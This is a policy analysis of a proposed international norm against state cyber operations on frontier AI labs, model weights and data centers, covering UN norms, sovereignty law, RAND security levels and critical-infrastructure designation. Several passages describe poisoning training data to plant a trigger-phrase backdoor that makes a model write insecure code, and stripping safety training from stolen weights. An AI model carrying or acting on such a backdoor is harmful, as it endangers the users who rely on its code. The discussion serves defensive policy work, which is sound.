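# A proposed norm against state cyber operations on frontier AI labs, model weights and data centers

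## What the norm would protect and what a norm of state behavior is

A norm of responsible state behavior is a voluntary, non-binding political commitment about what states should or should not do in cyberspace. United Nations members endorse eleven such norms, which date from 2015. One is that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure, meaning the facilities and services that a state designates as essential. Under the proposed norm, states would make the same kind of commitment not to sabotage, poison or otherwise attack the companies that develop the most capable ("frontier") AI models, the models themselves, or the data centers that house them.

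No government has published a full text of that promise. Parts of it appear in a one-line request by South Africa at the UN, older norms that diplomats could extend, and proposals by researchers. The worry behind it is easier to find in print. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, the think tank IAPS warned that adversaries such as China and Russia may try to steal from AI data centers or sabotage AI systems on which armies and industries rely. IAPS was advising Western governments on defense, but a norm would have to restrain those governments too, since China and Russia have no reason to accept a promise that binds only them.

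### What an attacker could steal, break or corrupt

A frontier AI lab, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is a company or institute that develops the most capable general-purpose models. Its most valuable possession is its models' weights, the billions of numbers a model learns during training, which are stored in very large files. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. A thief who copies them avoids the cost of training and pays only for inference, which means running the model for users and costs far less. RAND (2024), an American research organization, cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

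Both kinds of work take place in data centers, where hundreds of thousands of specialized chips work together, according to IAPS. The chips need a great deal of electricity and constant cooling, and IAPS lists power systems, cooling equipment and cables among the parts an attacker could tamper with before installation. The lab often rents the building from a cloud company, and the building may be in another country. An attack on a lab can therefore hit property that the lab does not own, in a country whose government has no authority over the lab.

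Suppose a lab is three months into a four-month training run, and its previous model is answering customers' questions from the same building. A foreign intelligence service has gained hidden access to the lab's network.

If the service copies the weights out (exfiltration), the lab may not notice, because training continues and customers still get their answers. The loss is permanent because nobody can recall a copied file, and the thief can use the model in ways the lab would never allow. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an effort to raise the labs' defenses, pointed out in a talk that a thief can remove the model's safety training (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*).

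If the service instead commits sabotage by disabling the cooling, the chips shut down, which stops both the training run and the service to customers. If the lab saved a recent copy of the weights, it loses mostly time. Thiergart argued that this could be the most serious loss, because once AI models do much of the work of AI research, progress may compound so fast that a lab knocked out for days or weeks never catches up. This is a conjecture, and Thiergart acknowledged that nobody knows how long a delay would put a lab permanently behind. Sabotage can also be slow and covert, leaving a model that performs worse than it should while its makers spend money looking for the reason.

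An intelligence service could poison a model by slipping altered documents into its training data, without damaging any equipment. Training would finish on schedule, and the lab would release a model that writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in a request. Most of the harm would fall on the model's users, who may live in countries uninvolved in the dispute or in the attacker's own country.

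An intruder could use the same hidden access to a lab's network for any of these operations, so a lab that finds one cannot easily tell whether it came to copy, break or corrupt something. This makes it hard to write a norm that forbids some of these operations and tolerates the others.

### Norms, treaties and customary law

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. A rule of customary international law forms when states consistently behave in some way and accept that the law requires it, and it binds every state except those that persistently objected while it was forming. A state that breaks either kind of rule is legally responsible, and the state it wronged may respond with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the wrongdoer stop.

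A norm is not legally binding, so breaking it is not in itself a breach of law, although the same act may also violate a treaty or customary law. Other governments can respond politically by protesting, publicly naming the state responsible and pointing to its earlier promise. A norm is far easier to agree on than a treaty, because no parliament has to ratify it and no state puts its legal position at risk. It may also become customary law if enough states come to treat it as an obligation.

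States do not always agree on whether a norm is a voluntary expectation or a legal obligation. One of the UN norms asks states not to knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by digital means. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026), a history of the latest UN negotiations, records that Israel and Portugal regard this as a voluntary expectation, while the Netherlands, the European Union and Iran regard it as existing law. Part of the confusion comes from the title of an agenda item. Until 2013, UN experts discussed norms and international law together under "Norms, rules and principles". When they moved law to a separate item, the word "rules" remained in the old title.

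Russia, Cuba and Nicaragua told the UN that voluntary norms cannot keep the peace, and Russia added that they favor states with stronger cyber capabilities. Russia and six co-sponsors have proposed a binding convention. Canada, Germany and the United States, among others, reply that the problem is states ignoring the commitments they already have. For attacks on AI labs, this reply is partly persuasive, because a treaty would not make a covert intrusion easier to trace. But it does not answer Russia's complaint about unequal power, because the states best able to break into a lab would also lose least if the norm were not kept.

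### How the eleven UN norms arose

In a 1998 resolution, the UN General Assembly first expressed concern that states might use information technology against international stability. It then set up a series of expert groups, each drawn from a limited number of governments. The second group reported in 2010 that states lacked a shared understanding of the norms that applied to them. The third concluded in 2013 that international law applies in cyberspace. The fourth, which met from July 2014 to June 2015, wrote the eleven norms. Later in 2015, the General Assembly welcomed the fourth group's report without a vote and called on all member states to be guided by it.

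That last step matters because experts from only twenty governments had drafted the norms. Cuba and Iran still object that the process was too narrow to express a universal agreement. But a working group open to every UN member acknowledged the norms in 2021, and a sixth expert group added guidance that year on what each one means. A second open working group, which sat from 2021 to 2025, began by reaffirming them. All member states have now reaffirmed them, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber norms*, and Kastelic found no state on record as explicitly opposing them.

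Adding a twelfth norm has proved much harder. Delegations spoke on norms more than 800 times in the eleven sessions of the second working group. Most wanted to implement the existing norms, while a smaller group wanted new norms or binding rules. The chair invited concrete proposals in early 2024 and received several, on AI and other subjects, but states had agreed on none of them by the end of the last session. Anyone drafting a norm for AI labs therefore has reason to present it as an interpretation of an existing one wherever the wording allows.

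### How well labs can defend themselves

A promise of restraint would matter less if labs could keep foreign intelligence services out. In 2024, RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels (SL) for protecting model weights, each corresponding to a stronger attacker. These levels are the usual measure of how well a lab protects its weights.

| Level | What the lab should be able to stop |
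|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how much priority the attacking state gives the operation. RAND intended SL4 for operations that a top cyber power can mount more than a hundred times a year, and SL5 for the handful that such a state cares about most. SL5 requires eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4, and keeps weights on a network with no connection to the outside world except where customers need the model. RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Its experts agreed much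 less about the upper levels than about the lower ones. Some thought SL3 measures would hold off everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

Two years later, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first standard for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They describe the attackers a lab at this level must withstand as institutions with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. A working data center that meets the standard is still a long way off. The Institute for Security and Technology, describing the project Thiergart co-leads in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, expects that on the present path AI will automate much of AI research before any lab reaches SL5. Thiergart has also asked whether a lab at SL5 could still serve a model to customers.

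Informal estimates of the labs' current security are close together. In May 2025 Thiergart placed most labs between SL2 and SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, put them broadly at SL3 and noted that in April 2026 unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. On December 4, 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays that report along with Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems.

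The objection has some merit, but Anthropic's own admission is stronger evidence than any outside score. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic conceded, by Faisal's account, that its safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer meets that bar. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, said the main steps toward better defenses are cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and giving fewer employees access to sensitive material. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, another account of the same report, that these steps would also slow the development of new models.

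All these scores are narrower than they seem, because RAND's levels cover only the theft of weights. Its researchers explicitly excluded the protection of a model's integrity and availability, which poisoning and sabotage threaten. A lab could reach SL4 and still depend on a single exposed substation. No comparable public score exists for those dangers, and the case for a norm rests on the simpler observation that labs do not expect to keep a determined state out.

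### Where the proposal stands in December 2026

Governments have proposed parts of such a norm. They have all endorsed the norm against damaging critical infrastructure, and some treat data centers as critical infrastructure or something close to it. New America's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a Biden administration memorandum that designated data centers as a critical part of American infrastructure, and a 2016 Chinese law that requires them to have cybersecurity measures. The same study found almost no effort specific to AI data centers. China also proposed at the UN in 2021 that states oppose the theft of important data from other states' critical infrastructure. That wording would cover model weights if a government designated a lab as critical, though China did not mention AI.

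South Africa came closest to the proposed norm. In 2024, Kastelic records, it asked for a norm against both cyber operations that use AI and "attacks on AI systems". The second part overlaps with the proposal, but "AI systems" covers a shop's chatbot as well as a frontier training run, and the wording does not distinguish theft from sabotage. Bangladesh also made a proposal about AI, but it concerned transparency and bias, not attacks.

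So far as the public record shows, only researchers have proposed the more specific elements. These include a ban on sabotage that names frontier labs and their training runs, a ban on poisoning civilian models, and the same protection for widely shared AI models that some states want for the internet's common technical core. Other researchers would instead deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, a strategy known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

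Official attention in late 2026 was on other questions, even after a year in which wars had reached data centers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for common baselines for frontier AI systems and independent oversight in an address to the Security Council on November 24, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Those measures would place duties on AI developers but leave open what states may do to one another's developers. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, examines lessons from the cyber norms for future talks on military AI. The discussion in Washington is about defense. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) calls for the government to treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility.

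As of early December 2026, no state is publicly known to have submitted a text on attacks against frontier labs, weights or AI data centers. The most likely place for one is the Global Mechanism, the permanent UN forum on cyber security, which held its first substantive meeting in July. Several delegations there raised the risk of disruption to data centers, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, and Australia and Egypt now lead a working group on technological threats to critical infrastructure. Most of the discussion of AI was about attackers using it. Delegations also asked the forum not to duplicate UN work on AI governance, so a sponsor would do well to present the norm as a rule about hacking.

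## What existing law and UN norms already forbid

States have not agreed on a new cyber norm since 2015, so it matters how much of the proposal existing norms already cover. Two of the eleven existing UN norms are directly relevant to AI labs, one on critical infrastructure and one on supply chains for digital products. International law underlies both, but governments disagree about whether it forbids covert intrusions that cause no damage, which are the kind labs are most exposed to.

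### The critical-infrastructure norm, phrase by phrase

Under an existing UN norm, a state should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity "contrary to its obligations under international law" if that activity "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or otherwise impairs its use "to provide services to the public". Experts from 25 countries, including China, Russia, Britain and the United States, explained the wording in the UN's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021).

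The phrase about international law narrows the norm more than any other, because a state violates the norm only if the damage was already unlawful. The experts wrote that none of the eleven norms prohibits action that international law allows. Lawful countermeasures therefore fall outside the norm. Governments that endorse the norm can also disagree about what it forbids, so a government can carry out an operation its lawyers consider lawful and still claim to respect the norm.

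The norm's phrase "intentionally damages" covers some attacks on a lab but not others. An intruder who disables a lab's cooling to stop its machines intends to impair them. One who crashes the cluster by mistake while copying model weights does not, and one who copies them without a crash causes no damage. The norm also applies poorly to pre-positioning, where a state gains hidden access in peacetime so that it can disrupt a network later. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), Masahiro Kurosaki, a Japanese international lawyer who has advised his government, gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign inside American critical infrastructure. He points out that those intrusions did no present damage but had serious strategic importance.

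The phrase "services to the public" raises a different problem, because the older model provides such a service but the one in training does not, and may not for months. On the most natural reading, the phrase limits only the part of the norm about impairment. Wrecking a training cluster would then fall under the norm if its government had designated it as critical, but slowing it down would not. That distinction is awkward to defend. The experts' explanation also offers little support for treating a training site as critical infrastructure, which they described as the backbone of a society's vital functions. Their examples include energy, water, finance, telecommunications and elections, but they did not mention AI or cloud computing.

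They did add that leaving a sector off the list does not condone attacks on it, and that each state decides which infrastructure in its jurisdiction is critical. In a 2021 report available through the Cyber Policy Portal, the first working group open to all UN members acknowledged that companies may own or run critical infrastructure and that it may span several countries. A government can therefore bring a lab's data center under the norm by designating it as critical, without negotiating with anyone.

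It is hard to establish how well states have kept the norm. No UN body rules on breaches, and the public record consists mostly of accusations. According to Kastelic, more than ten delegations in the working group that ended in 2025 cited cyber incidents in armed conflicts as examples of states ignoring the norms. They included Ukraine, Russia, the United States and China. Ukraine and Poland described specific operations against critical infrastructure. Cuba, China and Pakistan wanted an impartial international body to determine who was behind an attack, but the group's final report does not record the discussion of attribution.

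The norm can still have value despite states' poor record of following it. Kurosaki cites the International Court of Justice's Nicaragua judgment, under which a breach does not by itself weaken a customary rule, but a claim to be entitled to act that way would. China denied stealing the personnel records of more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, and Russia denied the SolarWinds intrusion. By the same reasoning, a state that damages a power grid and denies it does not weaken the norm. However, denial is easy, and a lab gains nothing from the norm if its attacker breaks it in secret.

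### The supply-chain norm and hidden functions

The supply-chain norm is broader. It does not refer to obligations under international law, and it covers digital products in general, so no government has to designate anything as critical. Under it, states should take "reasonable steps" to ensure the integrity of the supply chain and should "seek to prevent" the spread of malicious tools and "the use of harmful hidden functions".

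Those last words fit a poisoned model rather well. If a model is poisoned to write insecure code on cue, the hidden function is in its weights, and the people who rely on the code are the end users whose confidence the norm is meant to protect. The United Nations experts gave backdoors as an example of a hidden function and suggested that states prohibit functions that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems. The text does not prevent a government from treating an AI model as a digital product.

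The norm's weakness is that it mainly concerns what a government does at home. The experts' suggestions include certification schemes and security requirements for vendors, but the norm never plainly forbids a state to plant a hidden function abroad. One can infer such a ban, since a government that plants backdoors is not seeking to prevent them. But Iran thought it necessary to ask for an explicit promise that states would not abuse supply chains under their control to create vulnerabilities. Kastelic lists that request among the proposals that did not win consensus.

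The norm is also hard to apply to training data. Unlike chips, text that a lab collects from millions of public websites has no supplier in the usual sense, and an altered document on one of those sites is not obviously a tampered product. States could settle this with one sentence of guidance. Extending the norm to stolen weights would be harder, because a thief can copy a model without hiding anything in it.

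### When an attack counts as force or intervention

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, except in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization. The African Union (2024), in a common position on international law in cyberspace, treats a cyber operation as force if it is expected to cause physical damage, injury or death comparable to that caused by a conventional act of violence. Its examples include permanently disabling critical infrastructure or civilian objects. Britain also compares the effects of a cyber operation with those of a physical attack, in a statement that the United Nations published in 2021.

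By that test, an operation that set fire to a data center's power equipment could well be a use of force, but one that shut the chips down for an afternoon almost certainly would not be. Copying weights has no physical effect, and poisoning a model has none until the model is used to control physical equipment. Even when an operation is destructive, states may not challenge it as a use of force. Many lawyers regard Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, as a use of force, but no state has formally said so.

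The ban on intervention applies below that threshold. A prohibited intervention is one that is coercive and concerns something a state is entitled to decide freely, such as its political or economic system. Britain's examples are operations that falsify an election result, undermine the financial system or target essential medical services. They do not include operations against frontier labs, though a government could argue that its AI policy is an economic choice it is entitled to make freely.

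Coercion is harder to show. According to Kurosaki, copying weights deprives a state of a strategic asset without forcing its government to decide anything differently, and secretly corrupting training data also leaves that government free to choose its policy. The African Union defines coercion more broadly, to include any policy designed to impose restraints on another state's will, even if the attempt fails. Under either definition, coercion is easier to allege when the attacker states the operation's purpose. A government that disables a cluster and demands that its rival stop training is coercing that rival, but the ban may not apply if it secretly degrades the same training run, although the lab loses just as much.

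### Three views of sovereignty

That leaves sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory, as the rule most likely to cover a quiet intrusion. Governments disagree about whether violating another state's sovereignty through a network is unlawful in itself and, if it is, what counts as a violation. *Mapping the Position*, a survey of their statements, counted 27 states that had published individual positions and 55 that had published a joint one through the African Union. Kurosaki sorts the positions into three camps, which he calls pure sovereignty, effects-based and operational latitude.

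The pure sovereignty camp holds that any unauthorized access by one state to computer systems in another is unlawful, even if it does no harm. *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Opinio Juris, 2024) places the African Union in this camp. The African Union expressly rejected a minimum level of harm, arguing that only the most powerful states could make use of such an allowance. It added that an attack in one country may also violate the sovereignty of a third country where systems stop working as a result. This matters when a data center serves customers abroad. France takes a similar view of unauthorized penetration, and also counts as a violation any effects that a foreign state produces on French territory by digital means.

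The effects-based camp accepts sovereignty as a rule but looks for physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with government functions when judging whether an operation violates it. These criteria come from the Tallinn Manual, a study by legal experts that was hosted by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research center. CCDCOE also collects national positions, and its *Sovereignty* shows how much they vary within this camp. Japan considers that damaging or disabling critical infrastructure may violate sovereignty. Germany treats a target's status as critical infrastructure as an indication of a violation, but not as enough to establish one. Norway would count encrypting data so that it is unusable for a substantial period. Canada says that an operation probably does not violate sovereignty if the victim only has to reboot or reinstall an operating system.

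A halted training run closely resembles Canada's example, because a lab that restarts from saved weights has lost time but no machines. Canadian lawyers might consider this a nuisance, even if the lab believes it has lost its lead. But Canada's test takes account of economic disruption, so a long enough interruption could still qualify as a violation.

Britain and the United States make up the operational latitude camp. Britain says the general concept of sovereignty is not a sufficient basis for any cyber prohibition beyond the ban on intervention. The United States has said that some operations may violate international law "in certain circumstances", but it has not committed itself to sovereignty as a separate rule. Kurosaki thinks both governments want to keep their own intelligence agencies free to enter foreign networks.

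The table applies each view to the three kinds of attack, assuming that the attacker is a state and has entered the lab's network.

| Attack | Pure sovereignty | Effects-based | Operational latitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Unlawful on entry | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| Disabling the cluster | Unlawful on entry | Unlawful if the effects are serious enough | Unlawful if it amounts to force or coercive intervention |
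| Poisoning the model | Unlawful on entry | Disputed, at least until harm appears | Probably lawful unless coercive |

Kurosaki reports research showing that an attacker could have poisoned portions of the datasets behind major AI models for $60. He argues that pure sovereignty suits this danger because it treats the intrusion itself as the offense, before anyone can prove effects. But an attacker can poison data without entering anyone's network, by putting altered documents on a public website and waiting for the lab to collect them. The African Union's ban on unauthorized access would not cover this. The French position might, since it also covers effects.

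### Kurosaki's paradox

Britain and the United States have some of the most valuable AI assets in the world, but their legal positions give those assets the least protection, which Kurosaki calls a paradox. The positions that allow British and American spies to enter other countries' networks also leave both governments without a clear basis for calling the same intrusions unlawful when a lab is the target.

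Kurosaki supports the argument with the two governments' own policies. Britain's AI action plan describes computing infrastructure as "critical strategic assets". The Biden administration imposed the first export controls on advanced model weights, judging the controls necessary for national security, but the Trump administration rescinded them in May 2025. An executive order of June 2026 directs American agencies to prioritize the cyber defense of AI systems as critical national infrastructure. Kurosaki thinks these measures imply that stealing or corrupting such assets is wrong, but the legal position needed to say so is missing.

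If an intrusion broke no rule of international law, the victim state cannot lawfully respond with countermeasures. It can still impose sanctions, indict the hackers or expel diplomats, and the United States has indicted hackers with ties to foreign states since 2014. But when several allies impose sanctions, each acts under its own law, and Kurosaki observes that this does not amount to a joint finding that the intrusion was unlawful.

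Britain can already object to an attack that wrecks a data center, because it accepts the bans on force and intervention, so Kurosaki goes too far in saying that these positions leave AI infrastructure "unprotected". The gap concerns theft, quiet poisoning and mild sabotage. It is not obviously a mistake, since a government that gains more from reading its rivals' secrets than it loses from theft may accept it. Kurosaki argues that AI has increased the losses, though not that Washington must adopt pure sovereignty. When China was suspected of taking the personnel records in 2015, a former head of the CIA called it "honorable espionage work". But a state that steals weights gains the capability itself, rather than just information about a rival's capabilities.

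Kurosaki's forecast that customary law is moving toward pure sovereignty is less convincing. The support of the 55 African Union members for this view matters, and Austria has extended it to industrial espionage. But Canada and New Zealand expressly deny that every unauthorized intrusion is unlawful, and Germany excludes negligible effects. Kurosaki concedes that custom does not form by majority vote and depends on the practice of the states especially affected by an issue. The leading cyber powers have shown little sign of giving up intrusion.

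### The case that sabotage can be lawful

Two American law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, had examined the same gap from the attacker's side. In a 2024 summary of their research, the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, they considered whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data China uses to develop AI, but stressed that they were not recommending it.

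Corn and Jensen argue that China's AI research is very unlikely to amount to an armed attack, so the United States could not claim self-defense. In most cases the research is not an unlawful intervention either, so there is no earlier wrong to justify a countermeasure. Without either justification, U.S. sabotage of the research would have to be lawful on its own.

Corn and Jensen think data poisoning could be lawful. It is unlikely to amount to a use of force, and whether it is an intervention depends on what the attacker hopes to achieve. An operation that seeks to dictate China's actions may be coercive, while one that merely slows its progress may not be. They also compare sabotage to espionage, because they find no rule that makes either unlawful in itself. They point to a long history of peacetime sabotage, including Germany's destruction of two million tons of war materials in New York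 harbor in 1916, when the United States was still neutral. That history shows that states commit sabotage, but it is weaker evidence that they consider it lawful, since most governments that do it prefer to hide it.

Sovereignty is the larger problem for their conclusion. The summary does not examine it as a separate rule, although the abstract of the full chapter in *“Attacking” Big Data* (Corn and Jensen, 2023) lists it among the subjects reviewed. Under the African Union's position, American operatives would break the law as soon as they entered a Chinese network. China would probably agree. According to CCDCOE, it listed unauthorized penetration of another state's networks in 2021 among the acts that may violate sovereignty, along with disruption and damage. The United States might therefore believe it had acted lawfully while China believed it had a right to retaliate.

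By the same argument, if the United States may quietly poison Chinese training data, China may do the same to an American lab, provided that it is equally careful. Corn and Jensen rely on "carefully crafted precision tools", but precision is hard to guarantee when labs in many countries draw on the same public data. Their analysis and Kurosaki's lead to much the same conclusion, that under the view of the law most favorable to American intelligence agencies, the law does little to restrict a competent saboteur who avoids both physical damage and coercion. A voluntary norm could cover this kind of sabotage.

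### Reaffirming, interpreting or adding a norm

The easiest option is to reaffirm the existing norms and mention AI. States could do this at the next meeting of the UN's permanent cyber forum, and governments could designate their own data centers as critical at the same time. But reaffirmation would leave every disputed phrase unchanged, so Canada and the African Union, for example, would still disagree about how to treat an attack that halted a training run for two days.

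Interpreting the existing norms is a more promising way to protect AI. In 2021 the experts used their guidance to emphasize hospitals, which the infrastructure norm does not mention, after the pandemic had shown how vulnerable they were. States could add AI facilities in the same way, and they could specify that the supply-chain norm covers training data, finished models and a state's own operations. Kastelic records some support for expanding the guidance. Australia and the United States both spoke in favor of doing so for critical infrastructure, and other delegations proposed additions on supply chains.

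Guidance can record agreement that particular acts are wrong, though it cannot delete the words "contrary to its obligations under international law". Canada says that different approaches to sovereignty should not prevent states from agreeing that specific cyber activities are unlawful. Britain says much the same, and in its United Nations statement it called for clarity about the sectors most vulnerable to destructive attacks. A drafter can build on these positions. For example, Britain could object to the sabotage of a training cluster as intervention, and France could object to it as a violation of sovereignty, without either having to accept the other's reasoning.

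A new norm for AI labs could name its targets directly and omit any condition about international law. One of the eleven existing norms is already worded this way. Under it, states should not harm the information systems of another state's authorized emergency response teams, the specialists who deal with cyberattacks. The experts' general statement that norms do not prohibit lawful action still applies to that norm. The Cyber Policy Portal text of the 2021 working group report accepts that states can develop new norms while they implement old ones, but a twelfth norm would still need consensus.

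For sabotage, interpretation is the better choice, because the infrastructure norm already contains most of the necessary words. It can also go a long way on poisoning, with the supply-chain norm as the base. It fails for the theft of weights, which neither norm clearly forbids, and a drafter who wants to ban that would need a new commitment. An opening clause for the interpretive route might read as follows (the wording is the author's illustration, not a government's text):

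> States reaffirm the norms on critical infrastructure and supply chain integrity. They understand both to apply to the AI facilities and models described in this text, including those privately held, and to states' own operations. This understanding does not depend on any particular view of sovereignty in cyberspace.

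## Choosing which facilities and assets to protect

The clause above covers "the AI facilities and models described in this text", so a drafter still has to describe them. The text could protect whatever each state designates as critical, a list of named sites, the services the public relies on, or any facility above a technical threshold such as computing capacity. The same site could be protected under one of these definitions but not another.

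A hypothetical 300-megawatt campus has three halls. In the largest, which uses 200 megawatts, a frontier lab is training its next model. In the second, the lab runs its current model, which hospital doctors use to read scans. The cloud company that owns the campus rents the third hall to a bank and a video game studio. All three halls share a cooling plant and draw power from a substation outside the fence. The lab also keeps a copy of its weights at its head office in another country.

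### Letting each state designate its own

UN guidance lets each state decide what to designate, so the host government could bring the whole campus under the norm, only the hall that serves hospitals, or none of it. The lab's home government could designate the head office but not the campus.

Accounts conflict on whether the United States classifies data centers as critical infrastructure. New America reported that a Biden administration memorandum designated them as critical, while the American Security Project complained in *Securing the Stack* (2026) that the industry has no designation. Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024), known as NSM-22, sets the American categories. None of its 16 sectors is for data centers, cloud computing or AI. But data centers fall partly under the information technology and communications sectors,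 according to congressional testimony by Mark Montgomery (2026), a retired admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. An American data center can therefore be critical infrastructure without having its own sector. Montgomery asked Congress to make CISA, the federal civilian cyber defense agency, explain where data centers belong.

The June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), did not settle the matter. It tells agencies to prioritize the cyber defense of military, national security and civilian government systems, which is narrower than Kurosaki's description of it as directing agencies to defend AI systems as critical national infrastructure. The order's examples of critical infrastructure operators are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which would include some of the campus's customers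 but not the campus.

At the April hearing where Montgomery testified, most witnesses favored a separate sector for data centers, according to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*. *The Invisible Backbone*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a much wider sector that would also include models, chip manufacturing and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. The White House set a precedent against both ideas in 2024, when it declined to create a sector for space systems, partly because they were already so embedded in other sectors. The same is true of AI. ARI replies that no existing regulator covers AI's risks on the necessary scale, and that threats such as poisoned training data and stolen weights have no parallel in other sectors.

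Others doubt that a new label would help. In ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a critic, Krell, objected that Washington keeps "naming something critical without building the machinery needed to protect it". That is a good objection to a domestic policy, but it is weaker against a norm between states. With a public label, a country can show foreign governments which facilities it expects them to leave alone, whichever agency protects those facilities at home.

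Britain gave data centers that label in September 2024. A bill its government introduced in November 2025 would regulate most data centers of one megawatt or more, and those that a company runs only for itself if they are ten megawatts or more. All three halls of the campus would easily qualify.

China's 2021 regulations on critical information infrastructure cover important systems in sectors such as communications, energy and finance, along with any others whose destruction, loss of function or data leakage could seriously harm national security or the public interest. They do not name AI labs or data centers as a category, but the inclusion of data leakage gives Chinese regulators a clearer basis than American ones have for designating a system because its data, such as model weights, could be stolen. The American definition depends on the harm from a system's "incapacity or destruction",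 and a model still works after someone has copied it.

If the norm protected whatever a government designated, its scope would grow with every designation. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes an early American attempt at a national asset database, which grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006 and included petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco listed its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York listed subway stations individually. Foreign governments would not take seriously a norm that covered so many sites.

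Governments also keep some designations secret. The United States does not publish its NSM-22 list of the organizations whose failure would do the most damage nationally, and Chinese regulators notify operators individually. Governments cannot expect a foreign intelligence service to avoid a site if the service has no way to know that the norm covers it.

### A list of named sites

India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of protected sites for more than thirty years. In an agreement signed on December 31, 1988, each country promised not to take part, directly or indirectly, in any action aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations. Pakistan had feared for years that India would bomb its enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The agreement covers reactors, fuel plants, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of significant quantities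 of radioactive material.

Every January 1, India and Pakistan give each other the latitude and longitude of their nuclear installations, and each must also report any changes. The first exchange took place in 1992 and the thirty-fifth in January 2026, so the practice has continued through the Kargil war of 1999, the military standoff of 2001–02 and the fighting of May 2025. Neither country is confirmed to have attacked the other's installations. During the 2025 fighting, rumors spread that India had struck a suspected nuclear storage site at Kirana Hills. India's air force denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said it had no information of a radiation leak from any Pakistani facility.

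This record shows that two hostile states can keep up a narrow, routine commitment while most of their other dealings collapse. It does not prove that the lists restrained either government, because both had other reasons to hold back, including the danger of nuclear retaliation and of fallout drifting over their own people.

The agreement does not restrict spying, set a penalty for a breach, or allow either government to inspect the other's sites. Each side reportedly suspected the other of omitting an enrichment plant from its first list. The listed coordinates also do not show what happens inside a building.

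For an AI norm, a list would settle the status of the campus. If the host government listed it, all three halls would be covered, including the game studio's servers. The head office would be covered only if its own government listed it. Coordinates work less well for weights than for reactors, because a lab may copy weights to a new data center whenever demand rises. Neighboring governments would also have less shared fear of an attack, because a wrecked data center does not contaminate the country next door. An annual exchange of lists would be most practical between two governments with a few dozen large sites each, such as the United States and China, and much harder among all UN members.

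### Whether a list would help attackers

The obvious objection to a list, that it would help attackers choose targets, is weak for the largest campuses because many of their locations are already public. Companies announce these projects, and the research institute Epoch AI has used satellite images and building permits to publish the locations and estimated capacity of many of them. CyberScoop's report on the April hearing includes a photograph, supplied by Amazon, of a technician inside the company's AI data center in New Carlisle, Indiana. A foreign intelligence service also doesn't need a facility's address to break in through the network.

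The objection is stronger for less conspicuous assets. If a list included the lab's head office, a thief could learn which of many ordinary office buildings holds a copy of the weights. Listing supporting equipment would be worse. ARI describes the substations that serve AI data centers as lightly guarded and warns that a successful strike on one could take a facility offline for months. Even a list of well-known campuses would reveal which ones a government considers most important.

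Exchanging lists in confidence, as India and Pakistan do, would keep them from criminals and extremists. This would help because protesters and anti-AI groups have already attacked outdoor equipment at data centers with homemade explosives, according to the American Security Project. The rival government would still receive the list, but it is the party most likely to have the information already. On balance, the risk is acceptable for large campuses if states name the site and its operator and leave out network details, supporting equipment and any smaller offices that store weights.

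### Services the public relies on

A third approach is to protect the services a facility provides to people. The existing infrastructure norm already refers to "services to the public", and the American government has moved partly in this direction in its domestic policy. According to the Congressional Research Service, the weaknesses of early asset lists led officials to put more emphasis on keeping essential functions running, regardless of which buildings they depend on.

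On the campus, the hospital service and the bank would clearly qualify, but the game studio would not, nor would the training hall before the new model's release. Excluding the training hall is a serious gap, because the training run may be what a rival most wants to stop.

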